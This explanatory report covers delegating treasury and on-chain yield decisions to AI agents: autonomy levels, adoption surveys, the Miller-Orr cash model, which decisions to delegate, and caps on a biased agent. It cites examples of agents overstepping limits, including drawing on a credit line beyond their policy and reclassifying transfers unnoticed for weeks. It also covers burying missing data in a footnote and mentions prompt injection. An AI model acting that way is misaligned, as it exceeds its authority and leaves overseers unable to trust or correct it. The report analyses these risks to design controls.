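# Delegating Treasury and Yield Decisions to AI Agents: Scope, Limits and Accountability

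## Treasury work, yield and what an AI agent can do in them

An organisation's treasury makes sure it can pay its bills, invests its spare cash and manages its currency and interest-rate risk. Yield is the annual percentage return on money in deposits, funds, loans or similar instruments. Treasury staff have long used software for parts of this work, and since about 2025 some companies, investment funds and blockchain organisations have let AI agents make and carry out some of the decisions. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a bank's payment interface or a digital wallet.

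Many treasury teams are small, which explains some of the interest in automating their work. The Association for Financial Professionals, a US professional body, found in its Treasury Benchmarking Survey that 46% of organisations have fewer than five treasury staff (AFP, 2026).

### A day in a company treasury

The treasurer of a hypothetical American machinery maker with $38 million in the bank must first work out that total, because the company's subsidiaries hold accounts at several banks. Many groups use zero balancing, in which the bank empties each subsidiary's account into one main account at the end of the day, but much of the reading and adding up is still manual. Miarka (2026), in *Tech in corporate treasury*, found that about one in five large companies still work with spreadsheets and manual processes, and that about 40% of treasury departments run several separate accounting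 and planning systems with limited integration.

The next step is the forecast. Invoices worth $6 million fall due today, but customers pay late, and past experience suggests receipts of $4.5 million. Cash and liquidity forecasting was the challenge that AFP's respondents cited most often (49% of them). ATEL's *Treasury Compass 2026* (2026), the yearbook of Luxembourg's association of corporate treasurers, reports that European treasurers have ranked forecasting their top priority for seven years running.

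The next task is timing payments. The company owes suppliers $7 million today and must pay $9 million in wages on Friday. It could delay some supplier payments to keep more cash in hand, but this would annoy suppliers and might lead to late fees. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) describes the same tension at banks' payment desks, where ready cash prevents delays but could be earning more elsewhere.

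The treasurer can now work out how much cash is spare. The opening balance of $38 million plus $4.5 million of receipts, less $7 million to suppliers, leaves $35.5 million tonight. Friday's wages will use $9 million of that. Another $15 million must stay available for immediate payment, an amount called the company's liquidity floor. The remaining $11.5 million can be invested for a month if later receipts cover later bills, and the wage money can earn overnight interest until Friday.

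Organisations usually put such cash in deliberately low-risk investments. A money market fund buys short-dated government or bank debt and normally lets investors withdraw the same day. A time deposit locks the money up at a bank for a fixed term, often for a slightly higher rate. In both cases the yield is interest that a borrower pays, such as the government on its bills or the bank on a deposit, which it lends out at a higher rate. In its Liquidity Survey of 309 US treasury professionals, AFP (2026) found that organisations keep on average 83% of their short-term investments in bank deposits, money market funds, Treasury securities and similar safe holdings, including 42% in bank deposits alone. Three in four have a written investment policy that governs these choices.

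At 4% a year, $11.5 million earns about $38,000 in 30 days. A rival fund that pays ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) more would add less than $1,000 over that period, which is too little to justify risking Friday's wages.

The last job of the day is managing currency risk. The company must pay a German supplier €5 million in three months. If the euro rises from $1.10 to $1.20 by then, the bill will rise from $5.5 million to $6 million. The company can remove that risk by fixing the rate today through a forward contract with a bank, but it then won't save money if the euro falls.

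### A stablecoin deposit in a vault

Earning interest on idle money works differently on-chain, meaning on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger where programs called smart contracts hold and move assets. Suppose a blockchain organisation owns one million units of a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar. The tokens sit at an address controlled by a wallet, which is software that holds a secret key and uses it to sign transactions.

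The organisation signs a transaction that sends the tokens to a vault, a smart contract that pools deposits and places them in permitted lending markets or other sources of yield. The organisation receives shares in the pool in return. A curator sets the permitted markets and caps, and an allocator moves money within those limits.

A lending market is another smart contract. A borrower locks up, say, $1.4 million of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and draws $1 million in stablecoins. Borrowers usually do this to obtain dollars without selling their ether, or to buy more ether. The contract cannot check credit records, so it requires collateral to secure the loan. An oracle, a service that supplies prices or other outside data to a smart contract, reports the ether's value. If that value falls too close to the debt, the contract lets outsiders repay the loan and take the collateral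 at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it is meant to happen while the collateral still covers the loan.

Depositors earn the interest that borrowers pay, minus fees. If borrowers pay 6% and 90% of the market's deposits are on loan, depositors earn 5.4%. A vault fee of 10% of the interest reduces that to 4.86%, or $48,600 a year on a $1 million deposit. The rate changes constantly because the contract charges borrowers more as the share of deposits on loan grows. When nearly everything is on loan, depositors may have to wait to withdraw. Some advertised yields also include tokens that a project gives away to attract deposits, and that part of the yield stops when the giveaway ends.

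Deposit insurance doesn't cover any of this. The collateral can lose value faster than anyone can liquidate it, the oracle can report a wrong price, the contract can contain a bug, and the stablecoin can fall below a dollar. If the rate is higher than a money market fund's, the difference is at least partly compensation for those risks.

Ordinary companies have mostly stayed away from on-chain finance. In AFP's survey, only 1% of organisations were piloting stablecoins or tokenised products or using them in a limited way, and 9% were actively exploring them. On-chain finance still matters here because software can act there with few obstacles. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects decentralised finance, the network of lending and trading contracts just described, to be the nearest laboratory for financial agents. A program with a wallet can deal with these contracts directly,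 whereas in regulated finance somebody must first open an account, pass identity checks and settle who is liable. Gong does not conclude from this that decentralised finance is safer.

### Rules, models and agents

Three kinds of software can take part in this work, and vendors often don't distinguish between them. They differ in how they respond when, at noon on Tuesday, a customer of the machinery maker writes that the $3 million it owes that day will arrive a week late.

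A fixed rule might move everything above $24 million into a named fund at three o'clock, whatever the customer wrote. Such rules are old and useful, and Aldasoro and Desai note that payment systems already use them for simple decisions on small, non-urgent payments. A forecasting model estimates the day's receipts from past patterns but doesn't move money, and its estimate will be wrong by up to $3 million unless someone gives it the customer's message. An AI agent with access to the mailbox can read the message, lower its estimate, hold back $3 million and send the bank a smaller order. It can also misread the message or act on a forged one, errors the fixed rule can't make because it doesn't use messages.

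Much of what is called agentic treasury is close to a fixed rule. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes systems that sweep balances above a set threshold into money market funds or overnight deposits, then move the money back when it is needed for payroll. A fixed rule with a decent forecast could do most of this. A language model helps when the information is untidy or when someone has to choose among several permitted actions.

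Gong instead defines a financial agent by its power to create or discharge obligations. By that definition, a simple script that can spend from a wallet may count as a financial agent, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot commit anyone to anything does not. Gong's distinction is the better guide to losses, since money that has left an account is gone however simple the program that sent it. The older distinction matters more for designing limits, because people can work out in advance what a rule will do in every case but cannot do so for a language model.

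### Five levels of autonomy

How much of the decision is left to software can also vary. Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, sort the use of AI in payment systems into five levels. They had banks' payment desks in mind, but the examples below apply the levels to the machinery maker.

| Level | What the system does | Example in a company treasury |
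|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Gives simple rule-based alerts and answers balance queries; a person makes every decision | Warns the treasurer that the main account is near its $15 million floor |
| 2. Assistant | Recommends an action; a person carries it out | Proposes placing $11.5 million in a money market fund; the treasurer enters the order |
| 3. Operator | Runs a predefined workflow without a human trigger | Pays approved supplier invoices on their due dates and sweeps the surplus into one named fund |
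| 4. Actor | Adapts and decides within risk limits that a person has set | Chooses among approved funds and banks, picks amounts and terms, and delays non-urgent payments when receipts are late |
| 5. Agent | Runs the whole process with minimal oversight | Forecasts, pays, invests and hedges across all accounts; staff read the reports afterwards |

The two most important steps on this scale are from level 2 to level 3, where the software starts to move money, and from level 3 to level 4, where its own judgement starts to decide where the money goes. From level 4 on, the limits have to contain choices that nobody wrote down beforehand. The level names can mislead, because a language-model system at level 4 is already an AI agent in the ordinary sense, while a level 3 "operator" may contain no AI at all. The scale also doesn't measure how much money is at stake, and a board may worry less about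 a level 4 system with $50,000 than about a level 3 system with the whole payroll. Aldasoro and Desai's own experiments were mainly at level 2.

### How far adoption has gone

Surveys consistently find that treasurers are taking up AI, but estimates of how many let it act vary widely. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Treasury tech tools* (2026) covered treasury professionals at 142 large companies worldwide. More than half used AI for account reconciliation (matching bank records to the company's books) or expected to within 12 months. The share was almost half for cash-flow forecasting and liquidity planning, and more than a third for payments and for currency hedging. These figures combine actual use with plans, which often slip in this field. An earlier study by the firm, which it summarised in February (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2026), found that roughly half of large companies had some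 AI in treasury but fewer than one in ten had built it into daily work in areas like forecasting and fraud detection.

Surveys reported by professional bodies show a similar pattern. In the European survey that ATEL reports, 75 of 283 treasurers already used AI in some form and 57% intended to deploy it within a year. In September 2026 AFP reported that AI and automation had entered treasury teams' top five priorities for the first time, with 30% of respondents citing them. The AFP figure measures attention rather than use, since a team can rank AI highly without having bought any.

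None of these numbers separates companies that forecast with AI from those that let AI move their cash. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) comes closest. It reported in October 2026 that 80% of finance teams used generative AI for cash-flow management, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 5% used agentic AI for the same purpose, compared with 6% in 2025. The rise in generative AI use is steep enough to raise doubts about whether the two years are comparable, but the nearly unchanged figure for agentic AI is hard to dismiss.

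Some figures for agent use are higher. About a third of the treasury teams in NeuGroup's *Treasury’s AI Push Runs Into a Familiar Problem* (2026) were using or experimenting with agentic AI, a category that combines trials in test accounts with live authority. Treasury News Network reported on a survey in which 18% of respondents said their treasury or finance department used agentic AI. A lower, often-repeated figure of close to 7% of large US companies comes from PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025), a survey of 60 chief financial officers. Seven per cent of 60 is about four companies, and most of the 60 were not ready to let an agent start a payment.

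Even 5% may overstate the share of firms where an agent places spare cash, because "cash-flow management" also covers chasing customers for unpaid invoices. The most striking performance claim in the trade press, that firms with agentic AI have automated up to 95% of their receivables processes, is about this invoice work. The claim is worth following up, but it doesn't cover returns or losses on invested cash. The surveys suggest that AI-assisted forecasting and reporting are becoming normal in large companies, while agents with live authority over cash remain rare.

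Poor data is one reason. In NeuGroup's survey, 57% of teams lacked access to a single, consistent source of data. An agent with authority to act may invest an unusual balance that a person might have checked with the bank first.

On-chain adoption is harder to count because the public ledger shows every movement of money but not whether a person, a script or a language model chose it.

### The parts of a delegation

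Delegating decisions about money to an agent involves the same few parts whether the money is in a bank or a vault, and the machinery maker's $11.5 million illustrates them. The mandate states what the agent is to achieve and with which money. Here, the agent is to earn interest on surplus dollars in the main account without endangering any payment. People set the limits, or guardrails, in advance, and the agent may not change them. They include the $15 million liquidity floor; an exposure cap, which is the most that may go to a single bank, fund or venue; and a rate limit, which is the most that may move within a period.

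How well those limits work depends on how they are enforced. A bank, a contract or other software outside the model enforces a hard limit by blocking any forbidden transfer, whatever the model decides. A soft limit is an instruction in the agent's prompt or settings, and it works only if the model follows it. The choice of agent also matters, because two agents under identical limits can place the money quite differently. The people supervising the agent approve its larger moves, read the record of what it saw and did, and can stop it.

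Gong holds that the legal principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, remains a person or an institution. But responsibility for a loss can be hard to assign, because the agent also depends on a model, data feeds and perhaps a wallet operator or an oracle, and a fault in any of them can send the money to the wrong place. If the agent puts the wage money into a fund that then suspends withdrawals, the company still has to pay its staff on Friday, well before anyone has established who was at fault.

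## Which decisions suit an agent and which do not

The machinery maker could have avoided that Friday scramble by deciding in advance that wage money goes only into overnight deposits. Every treasury decision needs its own ruling in advance, because the cost of a mistake varies so much from one decision to the next. Six questions help determine whether a decision suits an agent: what is the most the company could lose, whether and how fast it can reverse the action, how soon a mistake would show, how fully someone can write down the goal, whether outsiders would gain by feeding the agent false data, and whether a fixed rule would work as well.

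### The six tests

The largest possible loss can be very different from the amount moved. Sweeping $10 million into a government money market fund puts little of it at risk, while a $200,000 payment to a fraudster may lose all of it. An estimate of the largest loss should include knock-on costs, such as those from late wages or a breached loan condition, and allow for repetition. An agent that makes the same $20,000 mistake every working day for eight weeks loses $800,000, even though each payment may be too small to need anyone's approval.

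An agent's mistake does less harm if the company can reverse it. A company can sell fund units the next morning, but it usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get a settled payment back, and nobody can undo an on-chain transfer. In the International Monetary Fund staff note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue that AI agents should not directly execute irreversible transactions without structural safeguards, because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, whereas a settled payment is final. Reversing an action can also cost money. A company can cancel out a currency contract with an opposite one, but only at the rate the market then offers.

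A wrong forecast of Tuesday's balance shows on Wednesday, but other mistakes can stay hidden for months. *Agentic Finance* (Callway and Grevy, 2026), a guide from the treasury software company Kyriba, describes a European company whose agent had been reclassifying some transfers between subsidiaries as low priority based on past patterns. No policy covered that judgement, and the treasury director heard about it from an internal auditor eight weeks after the launch. The story is anonymous and can't be checked, but it illustrates a real difference between agents and older scripts. A script tends to stop when it meets something unexpected, such as a new file format, so staff notice, while an agent may work around the problem and produce output that looks normal.

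An agent has to guess more when its aim is harder to write down in full. "Keep at least $15 million available" needs little interpretation, but "Stay on good terms with our lenders" needs a lot, and some of the relevant facts, such as a planned sale of the German business, may be secret even within the company. Callway and Grevy leave acquisition financing, breaches of loan conditions and renegotiations of credit lines entirely to people because they consider the context too specific to write down as rules.

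Thieves also have more reason to tamper with some decisions than others, since many would profit from a changed bank account number but few from a wrong cash forecast. They can forge an invoice or try prompt injection, which means hiding text in a message or document so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The bank may not catch the fraudulent payment. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported two industry leaders' warning that banks' fraud and identity controls were not designed for software acting as the customer.

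One of these tests can outweigh the others, so they shouldn't be added into a single score. If the possible loss is small enough, the company can treat mistakes as a running cost and accept poor results on the other tests. If the loss is large and hard to reverse, a person should approve the action, even when the aim can be stated in one sentence. If nobody can write the aim down, having a person approve the agent's proposals isn't enough, because the agent has already chosen which options that person sees.

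If a fixed rule would handle a decision as well as an agent, the rule is the better choice because it is predictable.

### The Miller–Orr cash model

A good rule for the most basic treasury decision, how much cash to keep in an account, has existed for sixty years. *A Model of the Demand for Money by Firms* (Miller and Orr, 1966) considers a company whose cash balance moves up and down at random. The company forgoes interest on idle cash and pays a fixed fee for every transfer between cash and investments. The rule uses a lower limit L, which management chooses, an upper limit H and a return point Z. The company does nothing while the balance is between the limits. When the balance reaches H, the company invests enough to bring it down to Z, and when it falls to L, the company sells enough investments to bring it back up to Z.

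The formulas are:

Z = L + (3bσ²/4i)^(1/3)

H = 3Z − 2L

Here b is the cost of one transfer, σ is the standard deviation of the daily net cash flow (roughly the size of a typical day's swing), and i is the daily interest rate.

They come from minimizing the sum of transfer costs and lost interest. Let z be the distance from L to Z, and h the distance from L to H. Starting at Z, a balance that moves randomly takes z(h − z)/σ² days on average to reach one of the limits, so transfers cost bσ²/(z(h − z)) a day. The average balance above the floor is (h + z)/3, which costs i(h + z)/3 a day in lost interest. The total is lowest when h = 3z. The daily cost is then bσ²/(2z²) + 4iz/3, which is smallest when z³ = 3bσ²/(4i).

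Suppose one of the machinery maker's subsidiaries has an account outside the group's nightly sweep, with a lower limit of $1 million, a cost of $50 per transfer, daily swings of $100,000 and an interest rate of 4% a year:

- The daily interest rate is 0.04/365, or about 0.0001096.
- 3bσ² is 3 × 50 × 100,000², or 1.5 trillion.
- Dividing by 4i gives about 3.42 × 10¹⁵, whose cube root is about 150,700.
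- Z is therefore about $1.151 million, and H is about $1.452 million.

The subsidiary invests about $301,000 whenever its cash balance reaches $1.452 million and sells about $151,000 of investments whenever the balance falls to $1 million. Either trade returns the balance to about $1.151 million, which is only a third of the way from the lower limit to the upper limit because idle cash costs money every day.

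Acowtancy's *ACCA FM Syllabus C. Working Capital Management*, a set of notes for accountancy students, warns that the variance and the interest rate must both be daily. Entering the annual 4% by mistake gives a buffer of about $21,000 instead of $151,000, and the account would then hit one of its limits almost every day. Callway and Grevy want a separate calculation tool for all such sums because they consider language models unreliable at arithmetic. Their view is too harsh on the best models of late 2026, but a calculation tool still gives an auditor a figure that anyone can reproduce.

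In the model, there is also little to gain from improving on the rule. The subsidiary makes about 80 transfers a year, which cost $4,000, and holds an average of about $201,000 above its floor, which costs $8,000 a year in lost interest. With the same floor and the same investments, even perfect foresight could save no more than this $12,000 a year. If the daily swings were ten times as large, the most it could save would be about $56,000 a year, which is less than a single successful invoice fraud could cost.

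Pooling money can save more than managing each account skilfully. *AgentBank* (2026), which proposes an on-chain reserve shared by many payment agents, estimates that the reserve would cut idle money by 52–77% compared with a separate wallet for each agent. The saving comes from sharing reserves and settling some payments internally, and a fixed rule could do both.

### What an agent adds to the rule, and what it can make worse

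Company cash flows are less random than the basic model assumes. Wages go out on known days, taxes fall due each quarter, and a growing business tends to accumulate cash. Miller and Orr extended their model to balances that drift up or down, but a forecast can help more, because only the unpredictable part of the flow needs a buffer. If forecasting halves the subsidiary's unpredicted daily swings to $50,000, the annual cost falls from $12,000 to about $7,600, before the cost of any extra planned transfers.

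Ordinary forecasting software can deliver much of that improvement. A language model can also use a customer's email or a contract clause before either affects the balance. Davidovic and Tourpe expect language models to improve liquidity planning and currency management by drawing on such unstructured data, which traditional models may underuse.

An agent can also handle exceptions. If a bank's data feed fails and the system records a balance of zero, a fixed rule may sell investments to cover a shortage that doesn't exist. An agent can notice that the balance is implausible and ask someone. But it can also understate such a problem. Callway and Grevy warn that a hurried treasurer may approve a recommendation that confidently covers eleven subsidiaries and mentions the missing twelfth only in a footnote.

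Staff time may be the larger benefit, and the $12,000 ceiling does not include it. Callway and Grevy cite an AFP survey of 240 treasury practitioners piloting AI agents, 58% of whom reported time savings of 40% or more on cash positioning and forecast preparation. Only 32% said without qualification that they could fully explain a particular recommendation to an auditor. For a team of four, the hours saved could easily be worth more than the extra interest, but the team loses some of those hours if it has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning afterwards.

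Agents can also increase the danger of many companies acting at once. A company using the Miller–Orr rule responds only to its own balance, so its transfers coincide with other companies' only when their cash flows do. But agents that read the same news with similar models may all withdraw from the same fund on the same morning. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has warned of such herd behaviour among treasury agents. Davidovic and Tourpe add that agents that time their payments alike could all need cash at once and clog the payment system.

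Research published by the European Central Bank in May 2026 found a related problem in simulations, where algorithms that learn by trial and error withdrew from investment funds too often. Staying in a fund risks a payoff of zero if there is a default, while leaving brings a small but certain return. Each default lowers the algorithm's estimate of what staying is worth, and once it has left, it gets few chances to correct that estimate. Language-model agents don't normally relearn from every outcome, so the result may not apply directly to them, but a company that rewrites its agent's instructions after every loss could produce much the same effect.

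### Ten decisions

The tests can lead to three outcomes. An agent may act alone within its limits, or it may prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves. In the third case, people make the decision, although an agent can still gather information for them.

An agent can handle **balance forecasting** alone. Forecasting moves no money, its aim is easy to state, outsiders have little to gain from distorting the forecast, and any error shows up in the bank's own figures within a day. Callway and Grevy want staff to review and approve every forecast, because staff may know about a pending acquisition or a difficult negotiation with a customer. That review makes sense for a forecast that goes to the board, but less so for one of tomorrow morning's balance. Because other decisions depend on the forecast, the limits on investing must still hold when it is wrong.

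**Payment timing** also suits an agent when someone has already approved the invoice and the agent only chooses the day. Paying a non-urgent supplier too late might mean a fee or a lost discount, but either would be modest and soon visible. Delaying wages, taxes or loan repayments can do much more damage and should need approval, as should any change to where the money goes. Callway and Grevy describe a control that flags a payment if the recipient's bank details changed in the previous 72 hours, and they point out that it would miss a fraudulent change made 73 hours earlier.

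Sweeps into approved funds meet nearly every criterion for delegation. The company can usually withdraw the same day, people have already chosen the fund, and no outsider gains from a sweep that is slightly too large. An agent can make these sweeps alone, though the Miller–Orr rule is often sufficient.

**Term deposits** differ from sweeps mainly in being harder to reverse. If the agent locks up $11.5 million for 30 days and a large customer then fails to pay, the company may have to borrow to pay its bills. The deposit pays only a slightly higher rate, so a short wait for approval costs almost nothing.

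**Routine hedges** should also require approval, at least until the company trusts its order data. A policy can state what share of confirmed foreign invoices to cover, but the agent may not know which orders are still confirmed. If the machinery maker cancels its German order and the agent still agrees to buy €5 million at $1.10 per euro, a fall in the euro to $1.00 costs the company $500,000. Callway and Grevy require approval for every hedge and want the agent to disclose when, for instance, its data cover only 70% of the company's exposure.

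**Drawing on a credit line** is easy to reverse, since the company can repay the loan, but it can have consequences unknown to the agent. Callway and Grevy illustrate this with a composite of several companies' experiences. An agent predicts a $14 million shortfall overnight, makes three transfers between subsidiaries and draws on the credit line before anyone arrives at work. The policy covers the transfers but doesn't mention the credit line, and the agent treats its permission as applying to both. The loan triggers a duty to report to the lenders, the legal review takes three weeks, and the company pauses the whole programme even though it has lost no money. A person with authority to borrow should approve each drawing, but an agent can still prepare the request. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026) describes a commodity trader whose agent does similar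 preparatory work for bank guarantees.

**Moving between approved on-chain markets** is harder to classify. Each transfer is final, but the organisation can normally withdraw from the market afterwards. Rates can change within minutes, so waiting for approval would often remove the point of moving. The main risk comes from outsiders. When nearly all of a market's deposits are on loan, its interest rate jumps, and an agent that moves in for the higher rate supplies the cash that lets earlier depositors leave. *AgentBank* uses the April 2026 liquidity freeze in on-chain lending to examine the trade-off between earning a return and being able to pay, and also estimates how fast automated depositors can exhaust a reserve. An agent can reasonably act alone here if caps limit the loss and the organisation doesn't need the money for upcoming payments.

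**Using leverage**, or investing borrowed money, should remain a human decision. Suppose an organisation has $1 million, borrows another $2 million at 4% and earns 5% on all of it. It makes $70,000, or 7% of its own money, instead of the $50,000 it would make without borrowing. If the borrowing rate rises to 6.5%, the profit falls to $20,000, and if the investments fall by 10%, the organisation loses $300,000 on them. An agent aiming only to raise yield would favour leverage in quiet periods, when its dangers are hardest to see in recent data.

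**Adding a counterparty** allows all later transactions with it. A mistake may not show until the new bank fails or the new fund turns out to be fake, and a fraudster would put more effort into getting onto the approved list than into influencing any single payment. People should decide whether to add one, using checks that don't depend only on documents the agent has found.

**Changing the limits** should also be left to people, because an exposure cap does not constrain an agent that can raise it. People should make the changes that tighten limits too, since an agent can already be more cautious by investing less, and raising the liquidity floor could block legitimate investments or transfers.

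| Decision | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Balance forecasting | Act alone | No money moves and errors show within a day |
| Timing of approved, non-urgent payments | Act alone | Small losses and a clear due date |
| Sweeps into approved funds | Act alone | Same-day reversal; a fixed rule may be enough |
| Moving between approved on-chain markets | Act alone, under tight caps | Approval is often too slow, but outsiders can exploit the agent |
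| Term deposits | Act after approval | The money is locked up |
| Routine hedges | Act after approval | Incomplete data can create a large loss |
| Drawing on a credit line | Act after approval | Legal consequences the agent may not know about |
| Using leverage | Keep with people | Losses grow faster than yield |
| Adding a counterparty | Keep with people | Slow detection and a strong incentive for fraud |
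| Changing the limits | Keep with people | Every other safeguard depends on them |

### Where banks, software vendors and economists draw the line

Callway and Grevy set the strictest limits. They want a person to approve every transfer, every use of credit, every change to a financial contract and anything that triggers a reporting duty, even when the action is within the agent's permitted scope. Their template for an agent's permissions requires two approvals for a transfer of less than $1 million between subsidiaries and marks drawing on a credit line "NEVER".

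They relax this as evidence accumulates. After at least six weeks of accurate recommendations, an agent may initiate routine transfers itself, while an approval system confirms them and staff focus on exceptions. Settlement between subsidiaries can become largely autonomous after two full cycles without an incident. They consider matching bank records to the company's books the most suitable task for full autonomy, because each item matters little and the rules are clear.

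Citi's client advisers describe a more permissive arrangement. In *Agenticism, Beyond the Transaction*, which the bank published in May 2026, Abraham expects systems increasingly to make and carry out decisions within boundaries that people set. His advice is more cautious. He recommends targeted pilots within existing processes and a written policy for escalation and for handling agents' failures. He also notes that many companies still lack a clear view of their own cash.

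Economists at public institutions mostly sort decisions by risk. In a policy brief based on their experiments, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people firmly involved. Davidovic and Tourpe call for human approval of high-risk or high-value transactions but warn that waiting for approval can create liquidity risk and make hedges less effective. They cite Singapore's framework for AI agents, which asks organisations to choose suitable uses, restrict the agents' autonomy and access, and set checkpoints for human approval.

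All of these authors want people to set the agent's limits. They disagree about whether a person must also approve each action within those limits. That should depend partly on how often the action occurs. A group with 40 accounts like the subsidiary's would make about 3,200 Miller–Orr transfers a year, or 13 every working day. A treasurer who has to approve all of them will soon stop reading them, and Callway and Grevy themselves say that a bare confirmation button only looks like human control. It is better for the treasurer to approve the rule for those transfers once and check a sample. A company that draws on its credit line three times a year can have someone read every request.

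## How much freedom to leave inside the limits

When a treasurer approves a rule instead of each transfer, the rule's limits determine how much the agent can decide for itself. Tight limits prevent the agent from fully using its information about the day's payments and prices, while loose limits let it pursue aims that differ from the company's. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s as the problem of optimal delegation, mostly with human managers in mind.

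### The delegation problem

In this theory, a principal, such as a company's owner, delegates a decision to an agent who knows something the principal doesn't. The principal chooses the set of permitted actions, and the agent picks the one it prefers. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses this problem for a principal who can't pay the agent based on the outcome. That assumption fits software, which has no use for a bonus, better than it fits a fund manager who receives one.

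Suppose the machinery maker divides its $11.5 million of spare cash between a government money market fund and a prime fund, which also lends to banks and companies and pays slightly more. The right share for the prime fund, θ, is between 0 and 1 and depends on what the agent sees that morning, such as news about the banks that borrow from the fund or an email suggesting that the company may need its money back early. The treasurer wrote the limits weeks ago and knew only that every value of θ was equally likely.

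If the agent puts a share a into the prime fund when the right share is θ, the company's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent is biased towards yield and aims for θ + b. With b = 0.2, it aims for 70% on a day when 50% would be right.

Holmström (1984), in *On The Theory of Delegation*, proved that the best permitted set in this setting is an unbroken range. For example, if the treasurer forbids shares between 40% and 60%, an agent that wanted a share in that range moves to the nearer end, so it overshoots by 10 to 30 points instead of a steady 20. The average overshoot on those days is unchanged, but the average squared error rises from 0.040 to about 0.043. Because this agent always overshoots, the treasurer only has to choose a cap.

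### Where the cap should go

Under a cap c, the agent takes θ + b if that is below c, and otherwise takes c. The company's expected loss is:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers the days when the cap doesn't bind and the company's loss is the full b². The second covers the days when it does bind, with θ between c − b and 1. The derivative of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is b² − 4b³/3. This cap binds when θ is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the average right share on those days is 1 − b, which equals the cap.

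With b = 0.2, the best cap is 80%, or $9.2 million, and it constrains the agent on 40% of days. The expected loss is 0.029, compared with 0.040 if the agent has full freedom and 0.083 if the treasurer ignores the agent and always puts half the money in the prime fund.

| Agent's lean (b) | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
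| 0.2 | 80% | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.5, delegation adds no value. The cap is 50%, and the agent would invest at least that much every day without the cap, so it always invests exactly half. The treasurer could have ordered that without an agent.

The cap doesn't have to be exact. With b = 0.2, the loss rises only to about 0.032 with a cap of 70% and 0.031 with a cap of 90%, but a cap of 50% raises it to 0.056, which is worse than no cap. Full freedom in the table includes borrowing, since an agent that aims for θ + 0.2 will sometimes try to put more than 100% in the prime fund. Banning borrowing alone gives half the benefit of the best cap.

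### Headline yield and the agent's lean

The lean b can come from the mandate. Part of the prime fund's extra yield only compensates for the chance of a default or a delayed withdrawal. Suppose the company's loss in dollars is k(a − θ)², which already includes those risks, but the agent is also credited under the mandate with m dollars of headline yield for each unit it puts in the prime fund. The agent then minimises k(a − θ)² − ma and chooses a = θ + m/(2k), so b = m/(2k). The lean grows with m, the yield that is wrongly counted in the mandate as a free gain, and shrinks as k, the weight on losses, rises.

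An agent instructed only to maximise yield gives no weight to losses, so it puts the maximum allowed share into the fund every day, whatever information it has about the fund's borrowers. By setting the cap, the treasurer has in effect chosen a fixed share. The agent's information about risk is useful only if the mandate requires it to weigh risk and delayed access to cash against yield.

### Assumptions that may fail for an AI agent

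The treasurer in the example knows the agent's lean, b, and b never changes. A treasurer using an AI agent can't safely assume either, because a model update or a reworded prompt could change the lean overnight. If the treasurer sets the cap at 80% for a lean of 0.2 and the true lean is 0.4, the expected loss is 0.088, slightly worse than always investing half.

Uncertainty about b calls for a tighter cap even if its estimated average is correct. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its average is still 0.2, but the best single cap falls from 80% to about 72% because losses grow disproportionately with the size of the overshoot. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* examines whether a principal in this position should offer different terms to different agents. If the principal dislikes large losses strongly enough, the best policy is one cap for all of them.

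The principal may not even know which way the agent is biased. The simulated algorithms in the European Central Bank's research withdrew from funds too readily, so their b would be negative, and a cap doesn't stop an agent from investing too little. The bias may also vary with conditions. In the setting that Melumad and Shibano (1991) studied in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, an unbroken range of permitted actions is best only if the bias doesn't change too sharply with the agent's information. If it does, the principal does better to permit just two actions.

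The assumption that overshooting and undershooting are equally harmful is also doubtful. The machinery maker loses some interest if it puts too little money in the prime fund, but it could be short of cash on payday if it puts in too much. If an overshoot is four times as harmful as an undershoot of the same size, the best cap for b = 0.2 falls from 80% to 60%.

The theory also assumes that the agent sees θ exactly, but a real agent makes mistakes. An unbiased agent whose random errors have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points does no better than a fixed choice of one half.

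A treasurer can't simply subtract 20 points from a human manager's request, because the manager will learn to ask for more. An AI agent that doesn't know about the correction may not adjust, so the treasurer could estimate its bias from past proposals and subtract it. This would work better than a cap while the bias is stable, but it would be a poor substitute for one, because the correction becomes wrong as soon as the bias changes, whereas a cap would still limit the agent.

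The theory also assumes that the principal keeps to the rule. A treasurer who sees the agent choose 70% can work out that 50% was right and may want to overrule the agent. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) considered a principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents over an indefinite period. They found that when the agents' bias is small, the principal still does best by giving them freedom up to a threshold.

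### Insurers choosing within a rating class

American insurance companies are a large-scale example of managers keeping to a limit but taking more risk inside it. Regulators require them to hold capital against their bonds based on credit rating, a letter grade for the risk of default. Bonds rated from AAA, the safest grade, down to A form one class, and insurers must hold $0.30 of capital for every $100 of them. The requirement rises to $0.96 for BBB bonds and $16.96 for CCC. Two bonds in the same class require the same capital even if the market considers one much riskier.

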